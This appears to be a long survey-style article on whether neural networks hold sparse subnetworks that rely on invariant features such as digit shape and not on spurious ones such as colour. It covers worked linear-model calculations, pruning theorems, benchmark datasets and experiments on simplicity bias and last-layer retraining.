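# Whether neural networks contain sparse subnetworks that rely only on invariant features, and how modular introspection could test this

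## What the question asks

A neural network is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a class label. Training sets the weights from examples. If the examples contain a misleading regularity, the network often learns to depend on it and makes mistakes when it disappears. In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) proposed that such a network still contains a smaller network that relies on the lasting, or invariant, features of the input and does better under new conditions. Deleting some weights and leaving the others unchanged would yield this smaller network. To look for it, they froze the weights and learned which ones to keep. In their slides, they call this "modular subnetwork introspection", or modular introspection for short.

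### Digits with misleading colours

The usual test case starts from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Researchers give each of the ten classes a colour and paint most training images to match, so nearly all the 3s might be green and nearly all the 7s blue. A green 3 is then an aligned example, because it follows the pattern, and a blue 3 is a conflicting one. If 1% of the training images are conflicting, a classifier that uses only colour gets the other 99% right. On test images with random colours, it gets about 10% right, the same as guessing.

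Shape is the invariant feature in this example because its relation to the label stays the same however the images are coloured. Colour is the spurious feature, since it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Whether a feature is invariant or spurious depends on the range of conditions considered. If 3s were green in every image anyone ever collected, there would be nothing wrong with using colour to recognise them.

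Ordinary training gives no direct reason to prefer shape. Its usual name is empirical risk minimisation, and it means choosing the weights θ that make the average error over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's output for image xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct label, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. A network that uses colour and memorises the few conflicting images can reach the same low loss as one that uses shape. Whether training produces the first or the second depends a good deal on which is easier to learn. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, suspect that the spurious feature, here colour, is often easier.

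Networks rarely rely entirely on the invariant feature or entirely on the spurious one. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks on digits whose background colour was correlated with the class, and tested them on images where it was not. The networks scored 88.9% when 1% of the training examples conflicted with the correlation, 75.1% when 0.5% did, and 66.1% when 0.3% did. A network that used only colour would have scored near 10%, so even the networks trained with 0.3% conflicting examples had learned a good deal about shape. This is some reason to expect a subnetwork that relies on shape, though shape and colour could also be so mixed up in the same weights that deleting weights could not separate them.

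### Environments

An environment is one set of conditions under which data are collected, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. For the digits, environments differ in how often colour matches class. Arjovsky and colleagues built a version with two classes (digits 0–4 and 5–9) and two colours, in which colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test environment. They also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape could predict at most 75% of them and colour was more predictive during training. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0%.

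The aim, as they put it formally, is a predictor f with a small worst-case risk

R^OOD(f) = maxₑ Rᵉ(f)

where Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss in environment e and the maximum runs over all the environments that might come up, including ones absent from training. Nobody can measure that maximum directly. Experiments report out-of-distribution accuracy instead, which is accuracy on data that differ from the training data, here mostly data in which the spurious correlation is gone or reversed. The two cases need separate reading. A pure colour-reader scores at chance when colours are random and below chance when the correlation is reversed, so a score of 17% in one experiment and 17% in another can mean quite different things.

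Label noise also affects whether a module loses accuracy by ignoring colour. Zhang and colleagues assume that the invariant features contain all the information about the label, which they call the realizable assumption. The two-class digits with flipped labels violate this assumption. Ten-class digits with clean labels nearly satisfy it, so a module that uses only shape need not be less accurate.

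### From choosing inputs to choosing weights

The idea of getting stable predictions by leaving things out is older than its use on deep networks. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, studied a target Y that depends linearly on some of p measured inputs X. They assumed that in every environment e

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

where μ is a constant and the coefficients γ* are zero outside some set S* of inputs. The distribution of the inputs may change in any way between environments. The error εᵉ must keep the same distribution throughout, and it must be independent of the inputs in S*. Their procedure goes through every subset of the inputs and tests whether one regression on that subset fits all the environments equally well, with the same spread of errors. It discards the subsets that fail and returns the inputs common to all that pass. If each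 test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the result includes an input from outside S* with probability at most α.

One of their examples comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary observations, so the empty set of inputs fails the test. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the remaining difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passes.

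With a single environment the procedure identifies no inputs, because the empty set passes trivially and so no input is common to all passing subsets. Something similar holds for the digits. Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, used noisy labels like those of Arjovsky and colleagues and varied how much the colouring differed between the two training environments. They point out that if the colouring rates are equal, no algorithm can identify the invariant correlation.

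Selecting a subset of inputs does not work for images. A model with p inputs has 2^p subsets to test, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels. No subset of pixels isolates shape either, because every inked pixel carries both colour and shape. The network has to separate the two after it has computed something from the pixels. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues note that using a subset of the inputs amounts to setting some parameters of a linear model to zero, and suggest that zeros in the right places might help a deep network too. The analogy is loose, because a zero in a linear model removes a known input, while a zero in a deep network removes a connection between two internal units that may not represent any one feature. The error guarantee of Peters and colleagues also does not extend to deep networks.

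Other researchers kept the comparison between environments, or between groups of examples, and built it into the training of the whole network. Three of their methods come up repeatedly as rivals or partners of the subnetwork approach:

- Invariant risk minimisation, due to Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for an internal representation of the input on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.
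- Risk extrapolation, introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), penalises differences between the risks in the training environments, in its simpler form by adding their variance to the loss.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied to large networks, minimises the loss on the worst-off of several predefined groups of training examples, such as the blue 3s.

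These methods can work, but they can also fail. Invariant risk minimisation raised test accuracy on the two-class digits from 17.1% to 66.9%. Sagawa and colleagues tested their method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, and found that test accuracy for the worst group was 41.1%, the same as with ordinary training. The network was large enough to fit every training image, so the training loss was near zero in all groups and there was no gap between them to correct. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 86.7% only with much stronger regularisation, meaning a heavy penalty on large weights.

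### Masks and subnetworks

All three methods change the weights. Modular introspection leaves them alone and puts a mask over them. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight, and the subnetwork it defines is

f(x; m⊙θ)

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. If a toy network has weights (0.8, −0.3, 1.2, 0.1, −0.7) and the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), the subnetwork has weights (0.8, 0, 1.2, 0, 0). The full network before any removal is the dense network. Sparsity is the share of weights that the mask removes, 60% in the toy case. Some papers use the word for the share that remains, so their figures need converting. A mask can also act on larger units. De Moura Matos and colleagues switch off whole neurons and filters, which makes the remaining network cheaper to run.

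A module is a subnetwork found by searching for one stated function, here recognising the digit. Trying every mask is impossible because even a small network with 266,000 weights has 2^266,000 of them.

### The original lottery ticket hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues called their claim the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, after an earlier claim that resembles it and is easy to confuse with it. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, wanted to know why the small networks that remain after pruning (the removal of unneeded weights) are so hard to train from scratch. Their hypothesis says that a dense network with random initial weights θ₀ contains a much smaller subnetwork f(x; m⊙θ₀) which, trained on its own, matches the test accuracy of the dense network in at most the same number of training steps. They called such subnetworks winning tickets and found them in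 four steps:

1. Start a network from random weights θ₀.
2. Train it.
3. Remove the weights with the smallest magnitude, which gives the mask m.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in θ₀.

The resulting subnetwork is then trained to test it. Frankle and Carbin mostly repeated the cycle over several rounds, removing a few more weights each time. On a 266,000-weight network for plain MNIST, a subnetwork with 79% of the weights removed reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the dense network. With about 86% removed, test accuracy was a little over 0.3 percentage points higher than the dense network's. When they kept the mask but drew new random initial weights, the subnetwork lost its advantage and learned more slowly than the dense network, so the initial values mattered as well as the pattern of connections.

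Frankle and Carbin's work does not concern spurious features. Their tickets had to match the dense network on test data from the same distribution as the training data, whereas Zhang and colleagues look for a subnetwork that beats the dense network on data from a changed distribution. The masks also differ, because Frankle and Carbin kept the large weights without selecting for any particular function.

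Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) came closer to answering this question in *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*. They took tickets found in one domain, retrained them in a dissimilar one, and concluded that the tickets do not simply overfit to the original domain. But because the tickets were retrained on data from the new domain, the study did not test whether they can handle a broken correlation without retraining.

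### Three claims

The literature often runs together three claims that need different evidence.

- Claim A: the module exists in the trained weights as they stand. For some mask m, the subnetwork f(x; m⊙θ), with θ the trained weights and no further training, has better out-of-distribution accuracy than the dense network.
- Claim B: the module's structure generalises better when retrained. Reset the surviving weights to their initial values θ₀, train f(x; m⊙θ₀) again, and it beats the dense network out of distribution.
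- Claim C: biased data alone are enough to find the module.

Zhang and colleagues assert A and B in neighbouring sentences of their abstract. They first report unbiased subnetworks inside biased models, which is A. They then state that the full network contains a subnetwork "with proper structure" that can do better out of distribution. This could be A again, but their method for exploiting the subnetwork, modular risk minimisation, retrains it from its initial weights, so its accuracy after retraining is evidence about B.

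Either can be true without the other. A module that works with the trained weights may depend on their particular values, and retraining it on the same biased images could make it rely on colour again. A mask could also leave so few paths for colour information that the subnetwork retrains well, even though the trained weights under that mask predict badly because they had adjusted to neighbouring weights that the mask removed. Testing B also requires choosing how far back to reset the weights. The forum post *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity* reports that resetting to the initial weights did not scale well, and that the later practice was to rewind to an early point in training.

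Claim A could mean only that the subnetwork does better than the dense network when the correlation breaks (the weak reading), or that it relies only on invariant features (the strong reading). Better accuracy does not establish the strong reading, since a subnetwork that used colour half as much would also score higher. Even the weak reading can fail. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a test of the method of Zhang and colleagues on two-part images in which the spurious part predicted the label perfectly during training. The network learned to ignore the other part, and the subnetworks the method found did no better than random.

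Conversely, A may be too easy to satisfy. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) reports a theorem that a sufficiently large network with random weights contains, without any training, a subnetwork about as accurate as any given target network. The theorem is about very large random networks, so it does not settle what happens in trained networks of ordinary size. But it does mean that finding a good subnetwork in a trained network is weak evidence that training created it.

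Claim C decides whether any of this is useful in practice, because someone who already has plenty of images with random colours could train on them. In *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) separate whether an unbiased subnetwork exists from how to extract it, and they note that the evidence for existence came mainly from searches guided by unbiased samples. Zhang and colleagues' introspection experiment was an oracle search of this kind, with search data from the test distribution.

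"Biased data alone" also covers more than one situation. De Moura Matos and colleagues learn their masks on the biased training set, but the main version of their method also uses a label for each example's spurious feature, such as the background colour of the digits. In a second version, they replace these labels with the predictions of another, briefly trained network, because they assume that networks learn the spurious feature first. Where shape is easier to learn, that assumption would mislead the search.

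## A linear model in which the answer can be calculated

For a linear classifier whose inputs already separate the invariant feature from the spurious ones, we can write down the right mask in advance, which we can't do for a deep network. We can also calculate the error of every possible mask by counting. Zhang and colleagues used such a model to motivate their search. Park and colleagues added random masks and proved two theorems about the resulting model.

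### Sixteen weights

The label Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One invariant input, Z_inv, always equals Y. There are also D spurious inputs Z₁, …, Z_D, and each of them independently equals Y with probability p and −Y otherwise. In training p is above one half. At test it is exactly one half, so the spurious inputs then carry no information about the label. The classifier predicts the sign of

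m_inv w_inv Z_inv + Σᵢ mᵢ wᵢ Zᵢ

where the w's are trained weights and the m's are the zeros and ones of the mask. Multiplying this sum by Y gives a score that is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

Suppose D = 15, p = 0.95, the invariant weight is 1 and each spurious weight is 0.3. If K spurious inputs disagree with the label, the full model's score is 1 + 0.3(15 − 2K) = 5.5 − 0.6K. The model errs when this score is negative, which happens once K reaches 10. In training, on average fewer than one of the fifteen inputs disagrees, and ten or more disagree in about two of every ten billion examples. At test, each spurious input independently has an even chance of disagreeing, so all 32,768 patterns of agreement and disagreement are equally likely. Ten or more inputs disagree in 4,944 of these patterns, so the test error is 15.1%.

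The same counting method works for any mask. The table also gives the average logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), which is the two-class form of the loss that most classifiers are trained to minimise.

| Weights kept | Training error | Test error | Logistic loss, training | Logistic loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 2 in 10 billion | 15.1% | 0.007 | 0.438 |
| 15 spurious | 2 in 10 million | 50% | 0.020 | 0.842 |
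| Invariant and 4 spurious | 6 in a million | 6.25% | 0.122 | 0.348 |
| Invariant and 3 spurious | 0 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.340 |
| Invariant only | 0 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

The training error barely distinguishes these masks. On a training set of 55,000 examples, about the size of MNIST, the mask that keeps only spurious weights would almost certainly make no mistakes, like the mask that keeps only the invariant weight. Only the mask with the invariant weight and four spurious ones has a substantial chance of making any, about 29%. The masks do differ in logistic loss, but the invariant weight alone has the highest. The full model has the lowest training loss of all 65,536 possible masks, because each spurious input is right 95% of the time and so adds to the score on average. Minimising the training loss alone therefore favours keeping every weight.

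A strict limit on the number of weights would help here. If only one weight can be kept, the training error is zero with the invariant weight and 5% with a spurious one. But this depends on the training data containing enough examples where the spurious input disagrees with the label. With p = 0.9999 and a thousand training examples, there is a 90% chance that a given spurious input never disagrees with the label, in which case the training error is zero with either weight.

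The row with three spurious weights shows that a subnetwork can have perfect test accuracy and still rely on spurious features. Even when all three spurious inputs disagree with the label, the score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is positive, so the subnetwork gets every test example right. But its score varies between 0.1 and 1.9 depending on inputs that have nothing to do with the label. If the score is converted to a probability in the usual way, confidence in the correct answer ranges from 52% to 87%. The subnetwork therefore satisfies the weak reading of claim A (better accuracy once the correlation breaks) but not the strong one (reliance on invariant features only). If the invariant input arrived at 0.8 of its normal strength, as a faintly drawn digit might, this subnetwork would get one test example in eight wrong, while the invariant weight alone would still get none wrong.

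Test error also doesn't rise steadily with the number of spurious weights. Adding a fourth spurious weight raises it from zero to 6.25%, because the four spurious inputs can now outweigh the invariant input when all of them disagree with it. Adding a fifth lowers the error to 3.1%, because all five must disagree with the invariant input to outweigh it. Adding a sixth raises the error to 10.9%. So even when two masks differ in test accuracy, the more accurate one may keep more spurious weights.

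### Why the spurious weights are there at all

When one input predicts the label perfectly, it is not obvious why training should give the others any weight. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) studied the smallest case, with one invariant and one spurious input, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They used the max-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points and which gradient descent approaches if it runs forever. This classifier ignores the spurious input completely, even though that input is correlated with the label.

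Real training stops, however. Park and colleagues followed the weights of the model above through training with a related loss, e^(−score), starting from small positive values. The invariant weight grows without limit, while each spurious weight settles at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 for p = 0.95. The ratio of a spurious weight to the invariant weight therefore tends to zero, but slowly, because the invariant weight grows only like the logarithm of the training time. Fifteen spurious weights of 1.47 add up to about 22, so the full model classifies every test pattern correctly only once the invariant weight exceeds 22. The invariant weight is about 4.9 at the ratio of 0.3 used in the example, and reaching 22 from there would take about 30 million times as much training.

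Park and colleagues also trained linear classifiers with fifteen spurious inputs for 500 passes over the data, and the average ratio rose towards 1 as p went from 0.6 to 0.99, so a ratio of 0.3 is not extreme either. If all sixteen weights were equal, the test error would be about 40%, counting ties as coin flips.

### What sparsity does and does not buy

Zhang and colleagues informally state a result comparing a sparse classifier with a regular one on data with such a spurious correlation. When the spurious feature has enough dimensions, the two perform similarly on the training distribution, but the sparse one has a better margin and performs better out of distribution.

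With weights of 0.3 and a hundred spurious inputs instead of fifteen, training error is even smaller, but test error rises to 38.2%. As D grows further, test error approaches 50% because the random total of the spurious inputs far outweighs the fixed contribution of the invariant one. A classifier that keeps only the invariant weight has no error at any D.

The margin of an example is its score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is its signed distance from the boundary. With only the invariant weight, every example has a margin of 1. With all sixteen weights, an example has a margin of 3.6 if its spurious inputs all agree with the label and −2.3 if they all disagree. The sparse classifier therefore has larger margins on the worst examples but smaller margins on the common ones.

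Sparsity alone helps little. A mask that keeps only three spurious weights is sparser than one that keeps the invariant weight and three spurious ones, but its test error is 50%, compared with zero for the denser mask. Zhang and colleagues therefore credit "sparsity on proper places".

A more recent theorem makes it precise which places are proper. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n inputs. They suppose that the true rule is k-sparse and that the learner considers only k-sparse rules. The number of training examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

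(d + k log n) / ε

where ε is the tolerated error and d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the rules are once the k inputs have been picked. The term k log n is the price of not knowing which inputs matter. Given that many examples, it holds with high probability that every k-sparse rule which fits them all has error at most ε on the training distribution, and also on any test distribution that agrees with it on the inputs used by either the learned rule or the true one. All other inputs may change arbitrarily.

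Both halves of that last condition are necessary. Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which every input is 0 or 1, the true rule is to output x₁, and the second input, x₂, is always 0 in training. The rule "output x₁, but reverse it whenever x₂ is 1" uses only two inputs and fits the training data perfectly, but it is always wrong if x₂ is always 1 at test.

In the model with sixteen weights, the theorem covers the mask that keeps only the invariant weight, because that weight's input has the same distribution in training and at test. It does not cover the mask with three spurious weights, even though that mask makes no errors, because the joint distribution of their inputs changes. A relaxed version of the theorem tolerates some mismatch if there is more training data. All three spurious inputs disagree with the label in 12.5% of test examples but only 0.0125% of training examples,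 so the relaxed version would require roughly a thousand times as many examples. The theorem describes which rules are safe, but it gives no procedure for telling, from the biased data alone, which of the rules that fit are safe.

### Two theorems about pruning

Park and colleagues aimed at exactly that difficulty. In their version a search learns, for each weight, a probability of keeping it: π_inv for the invariant weight and πᵢ for the i-th spurious one. The mask is then a random draw from these probabilities, and the error ℓ(π) is the chance of a wrong prediction over random examples and random masks. They write αᵢ = wᵢ/w_inv for the size of each spurious weight relative to the invariant one. Their Theorem 1 bounds the training error by

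ℓ_train(π) ≤ 2 exp( −2 (π_inv + (2p − 1) Σᵢ αᵢπᵢ)² / (4 Σᵢ αᵢ² + 1) )

and the test error, where p = ½ and the factor 2p − 1 vanishes, by

ℓ_test(π) ≤ 2 exp( −2 π_inv² / (4 Σᵢ αᵢ² + 1) ).

The first large bracket contains the average score in units of the invariant weight. The denominator reflects how widely the individual terms of the score can vary. Both bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent bounded terms falls far below its average.

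Keeping more spurious weights (larger πᵢ) lowers the training bound but does not change the test bound. Park and colleagues conclude from this that ordinary pruning on strongly biased data leaves an unavoidable generalisation gap.

In the example with nothing pruned, all the π's are 1, Σαᵢ² is 1.35 and the denominator is 6.4. The training bound is then 2 exp(−7.97), or about 0.0007, and the test bound is 2 exp(−0.31), or about 1.46. An error rate can never exceed 1, so this test bound doesn't constrain the test error. With fifteen equal spurious weights, the test bound drops below 1 only if each is less than about 0.18 of the invariant weight. Its lowest possible value is 2e⁻² ≈ 0.27, which it reaches when the invariant weight is always kept and all the αᵢ are zero, although the true error is then zero.

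Removing the spurious weights does not improve the test bound either, because the denominator includes all of them even when the mask removes them. The bound is 1.46 both for the full model, which has a test error of 15.1%, and for the invariant weight alone, which has no test error.

So a gap between the two bounds does not prove a gap between the two errors. For example, the mask with the invariant weight and three spurious ones has bounds of 0.72 in training and 1.46 at test, but its error is zero in both. The bounds can be tightened somewhat. For a fixed mask, a one-sided use of the same inequality bounds the full model's test error by 0.69, which is below 1 and so does restrict the error rate, though it is still far above the actual 15.1%. But no upper bound on the test error, however tight, could establish that the error is large. The evidence for a gap in this model comes from counting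 the errors directly, as in the table, and by that count the conclusion of Park and colleagues holds for the full model.

Their Theorem 2 concerns the remedy. Suppose one mixes the biased data with a share φ of fully conflicting data, in which every spurious input equals −Y. A spurious input now agrees with the label with probability (1 − φ)p, and the training bound keeps its form with 2p(1 − φ) − 1 in place of 2p − 1. Setting this factor to zero gives

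φ = 1 − 1/(2p)

which is 0.474 for p = 0.95. As a check, (1 − 0.474) × 0.95 = 0.5, so each spurious input agrees with the label exactly half the time and the correlation is gone. The training bound then equals the test bound. The share needed is large: at p = 0.99 it is 0.495, and it approaches one half as the conflicting examples disappear from the original data.

Both bounds are 1.46 in the example, which is again weak evidence that a search would now find the right mask. A stronger, direct argument is that on balanced data, keeping only the invariant weight gives the lowest loss of all 65,536 masks, whereas on the biased data the full model had the lowest loss. The last column of the table shows the reversed order. The order reverses because once a spurious input is uncorrelated with the label, keeping its weight adds noise with an average of zero to the score. Since the logistic loss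 is a convex function of the score, this noise can only raise the average loss.

The theorem mixes spurious inputs one by one, so a single example can have some that agree and some that conflict. In real images, however, a digit in the wrong colour is wrong in all its pixels at once. The argument still holds if whole examples are mixed in the same proportion. The full model then gets 47.4% of the mixture wrong instead of 15.1%, but each spurious input is still uncorrelated with the label, and the best mask still keeps only the invariant weight. In practice, Park and colleagues approximate the mixture by oversampling training examples that they infer to be conflicting.

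### What the linear case assumes away

These results require each weight to act on only one feature, which may not hold even in a linear model. Suppose the classifier receives two mixed inputs, U = Z_inv + Z₁ and V = Z_inv − Z₁, instead of the separate features. With weights 1.3 and 0.7, it computes 2Z_inv + 0.6Z₁, so the spurious feature still has 0.3 times the weight of the invariant one. However, no mask can remove Z₁ and keep Z_inv. Deleting either weight leaves a classifier that depends equally on both features and gets a quarter of the test examples wrong if ties count as coin flips. The full model, with one spurious feature of this size, gets none wrong.

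In a deep network, the later layers receive mixtures of this kind, and training can produce them. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. They proved that these units learn background features along with the predictive ones even when the background is uncorrelated with the label, and that linear networks in the same setting do not. A single weight leading out of such a unit may then carry both features, and a mask can only keep or remove the whole weight.

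## Choosing the data and checking that the invariant feature was learned

Only experiments can settle whether a trained deep network mixes the two features in this way. These experiments require data in which the experimenter knows and controls each feature, and a network that has learned the invariant feature. If the network has learned only colour, we can't infer from a failed search for a digit module whether a mask can separate shape from colour.

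### What the data must allow

The experimenter should be able to set the two features independently. Coloured digits allow this, because any digit can take any colour. The experimenter can colour the same images to make a biased training set and an unbiased test set, or show a network the same 3 in ten colours and see whether its answer changes. It is safer to test with the training colours in new digit-colour combinations, because a network may misread a 3 in an unfamiliar colour even if it does not rely on the correlation.

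The training set also needs some conflicting examples, and small percentages leave very few. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 1% is 600. Spread evenly over the 90 mismatched pairs of digit and colour, 600 images give six or seven per pair, and 0.3% gives only two. Park and colleagues warn that real datasets may severely lack diversity among their conflicting examples. Copying the existing ones would not add any. A "95% correlation" usually means that 5% of examples conflict, but the share can depend on how the colours are assigned. If someone recolours 1% of the digits at random from all ten colours, about a tenth of those get their usual colour back, so only about 0.9% conflict.

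Finally, the invariant feature should determine the label. In the original two-class Colored MNIST, the digit does not fully determine the label because some labels are flipped. The colour follows the flipped label, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) explains, so in training colour predicts the label about 85% of the time and the digit only 75%. If a mask lowers training accuracy from 85% to 75%, it may have removed only the network's reliance on colour, or it may have damaged the network. Using unflipped labels removes most of this ambiguity.

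Label noise also changes what the network learns. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analysed linear classifiers with enough irrelevant inputs to memorise any example. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorised example adds to the weights. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a share γ of n examples, and a share η of the labels is then flipped. A classifier that uses the invariant feature must memorise the ηn flipped examples. One that uses the spurious feature must memorise a share (1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη, which is more by

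n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)

examples. This difference is what favours the invariant feature, and noise shrinks it. With 10,000 examples of which 1% conflict, it is 100 examples under clean labels and 50 when a quarter are flipped. In the original Colored MNIST the advantage goes the other way, since there the digit classifier has to memorise 25% of the examples and the colour classifier about 15%. Qiao and Low saw the predicted effect in synthetic data. On real datasets with added noise, however, they found no clear evidence that methods resistant to noise beat ordinary training, so the effect may matter less there.

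### The datasets in use

Zhang and colleagues built FullColoredMNIST for their introspection experiment, with ten classes and the digit as the invariant feature. *SFP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a paper on pruning aimed at spurious features, gives each digit its own background colour in the biased images and a random one in the unbiased images. The dataset meets all three requirements, so it suits a first test of whether a module exists. It cannot show that the result carries over to harder features, because digits are among the easiest shapes to recognise. It also has only one spurious feature, with one value per class. This design is still in use. De Moura Matos and colleagues (2026) assume in their supplement that each class is strongly correlated with one value of the spurious feature.

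Each Dominoes image stacks two pictures. The top half is a 0 or a 1 and usually serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half comes from a pair that is harder to tell apart: the digits 7 and 9, a coat and a dress, or a car and a truck. Experimenters can vary the difficulty of the invariant feature while keeping the spurious one fixed, and they know exactly which pixels carry each feature. Dominoes are a more favourable case for the hypothesis than coloured digits, because the two features reach the network through separate inputs.

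Waterbirds, a dataset made by Sagawa and colleagues, contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background doesn't match the bird in 240 of the 4,795 training images (5%), and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 images. The features are realistic, and they can still be varied independently. But researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so a bird module might come from that earlier training.

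Experimenters using CelebA can't change the gender of the person in a photograph and leave the rest alone, so they can only choose among existing pictures. Gender is also a weak predictor of hair colour. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier given only gender would be most accurate if it always answered "not blond". The division into aligned and conflicting examples fits this data poorly.

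Two text collections raise a similar problem. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "no" and "never" are more common in contradictions. Inserting "never" into a sentence usually changes the correct label, so the spurious feature cannot be varied independently of the label. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious features are mentions of groups such as Muslims or women. The label is partly a matter of judgement. CelebA and the text sets can show that a method helps under fairly realistic conditions, but they are poorly suited to establishing that a module relies only on the invariant feature.

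### When networks ignore the harder feature

Good data do not guarantee that the network learns the invariant feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave networks an easy feature and one or more hard ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They measured a feature's difficulty by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with it. In one dataset, a single threshold on the first input separated the classes, while on every other input the classes alternated in five bands. Another dataset, Dominoes, had 50,000 training images, each showing a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck.

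After training, they shuffled one part of the input across the test examples so that it was no longer related to the label. Shuffling the digits left the networks unable to tell the classes apart, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect, even on the distribution of the networks' scores. This held for four standard image architectures, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone. On the synthetic data, the networks relied on one easy feature and ignored as many as 249 hard ones.

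They also proved a theorem for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one easy and one hard input among d inputs. After a constant number of training steps, the weights on the easy input are roughly √d times as large as those on the hard input, which have barely moved from their random starting values. In such a network, there would be no learned hard feature for a mask to find. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial images because features are easier to define in them, and they establish the bias more rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

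Two aspects of Shah and colleagues' design limit what we can conclude about the digits. In most of their experiments, the training data had no conflicting examples, so nothing pushed the network towards the hard feature. Shuffling also measures only what the output depends on, so the hidden layers could respond to the vehicles while the last layer ignored them.

One of their experiments is harder to dismiss because the easy feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while each hard feature predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the easy feature alone. They scored 94–95% on test data and 98–99.9% on training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions. Including some examples where the easy feature conflicts with the label therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on the invariant feature either.

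### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks trained on Waterbirds could recognise the birds without their usual backgrounds. A network trained normally with 5% conflicting examples had 73.8% accuracy on the worst group of test images, which rose to 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. For a network trained with no conflicting examples, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. A network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the two biased networks could recognise the birds nearly as well.

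However, all of these networks started from ImageNet weights. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) notes that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn the birds at all. The result from the pretrained networks therefore shows that biased training left the bird features intact, but not that it produced them.

The Dominoes experiments used no pretraining. Blanking out the spurious half doesn't reliably show whether these networks learned the invariant feature, because an empty square looks more like a 1 than a 0 and the network may still use the blank half. Kirichenko and colleagues instead froze the network and fitted a new linear classifier to the outputs of its last convolutional layer, using balanced data in which the two halves were uncorrelated. When 1% or 5% of the network's original training examples were conflicting, the new classifier performed almost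 as well as a network trained on the invariant half alone, for all three kinds of image.

When the training data contained no conflicting examples, the original networks scored 0% in the worst group. The refit still recovered the 7s and 9s and the clothes with high accuracy, but it failed for the cars and trucks, the pairing Shah and colleagues used. The two studies are therefore compatible. A network can represent a feature that its output doesn't depend on, unless that feature is much harder to learn than the competing feature and the two are perfectly correlated.

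Kirichenko and colleagues then applied the same refit to the standard benchmarks, using a balanced part of the validation data.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

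The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they should drop somewhat once the classifier stops exploiting the correlation. The gains on text are smaller. Without a model known to use only the invariant feature, one can't tell whether the networks failed to learn that feature or the data don't allow much better results.

Refitting the last layer can also succeed only partly. When an object's shape and texture indicate different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet predicts the shape's class in 21.4% of the cases where it predicts either of the two. Refitting its last layer on images with scrambled texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. A feature can be learned to different degrees, and some of these networks had apparently learned shape only in part, or in a form that a linear layer could not use.

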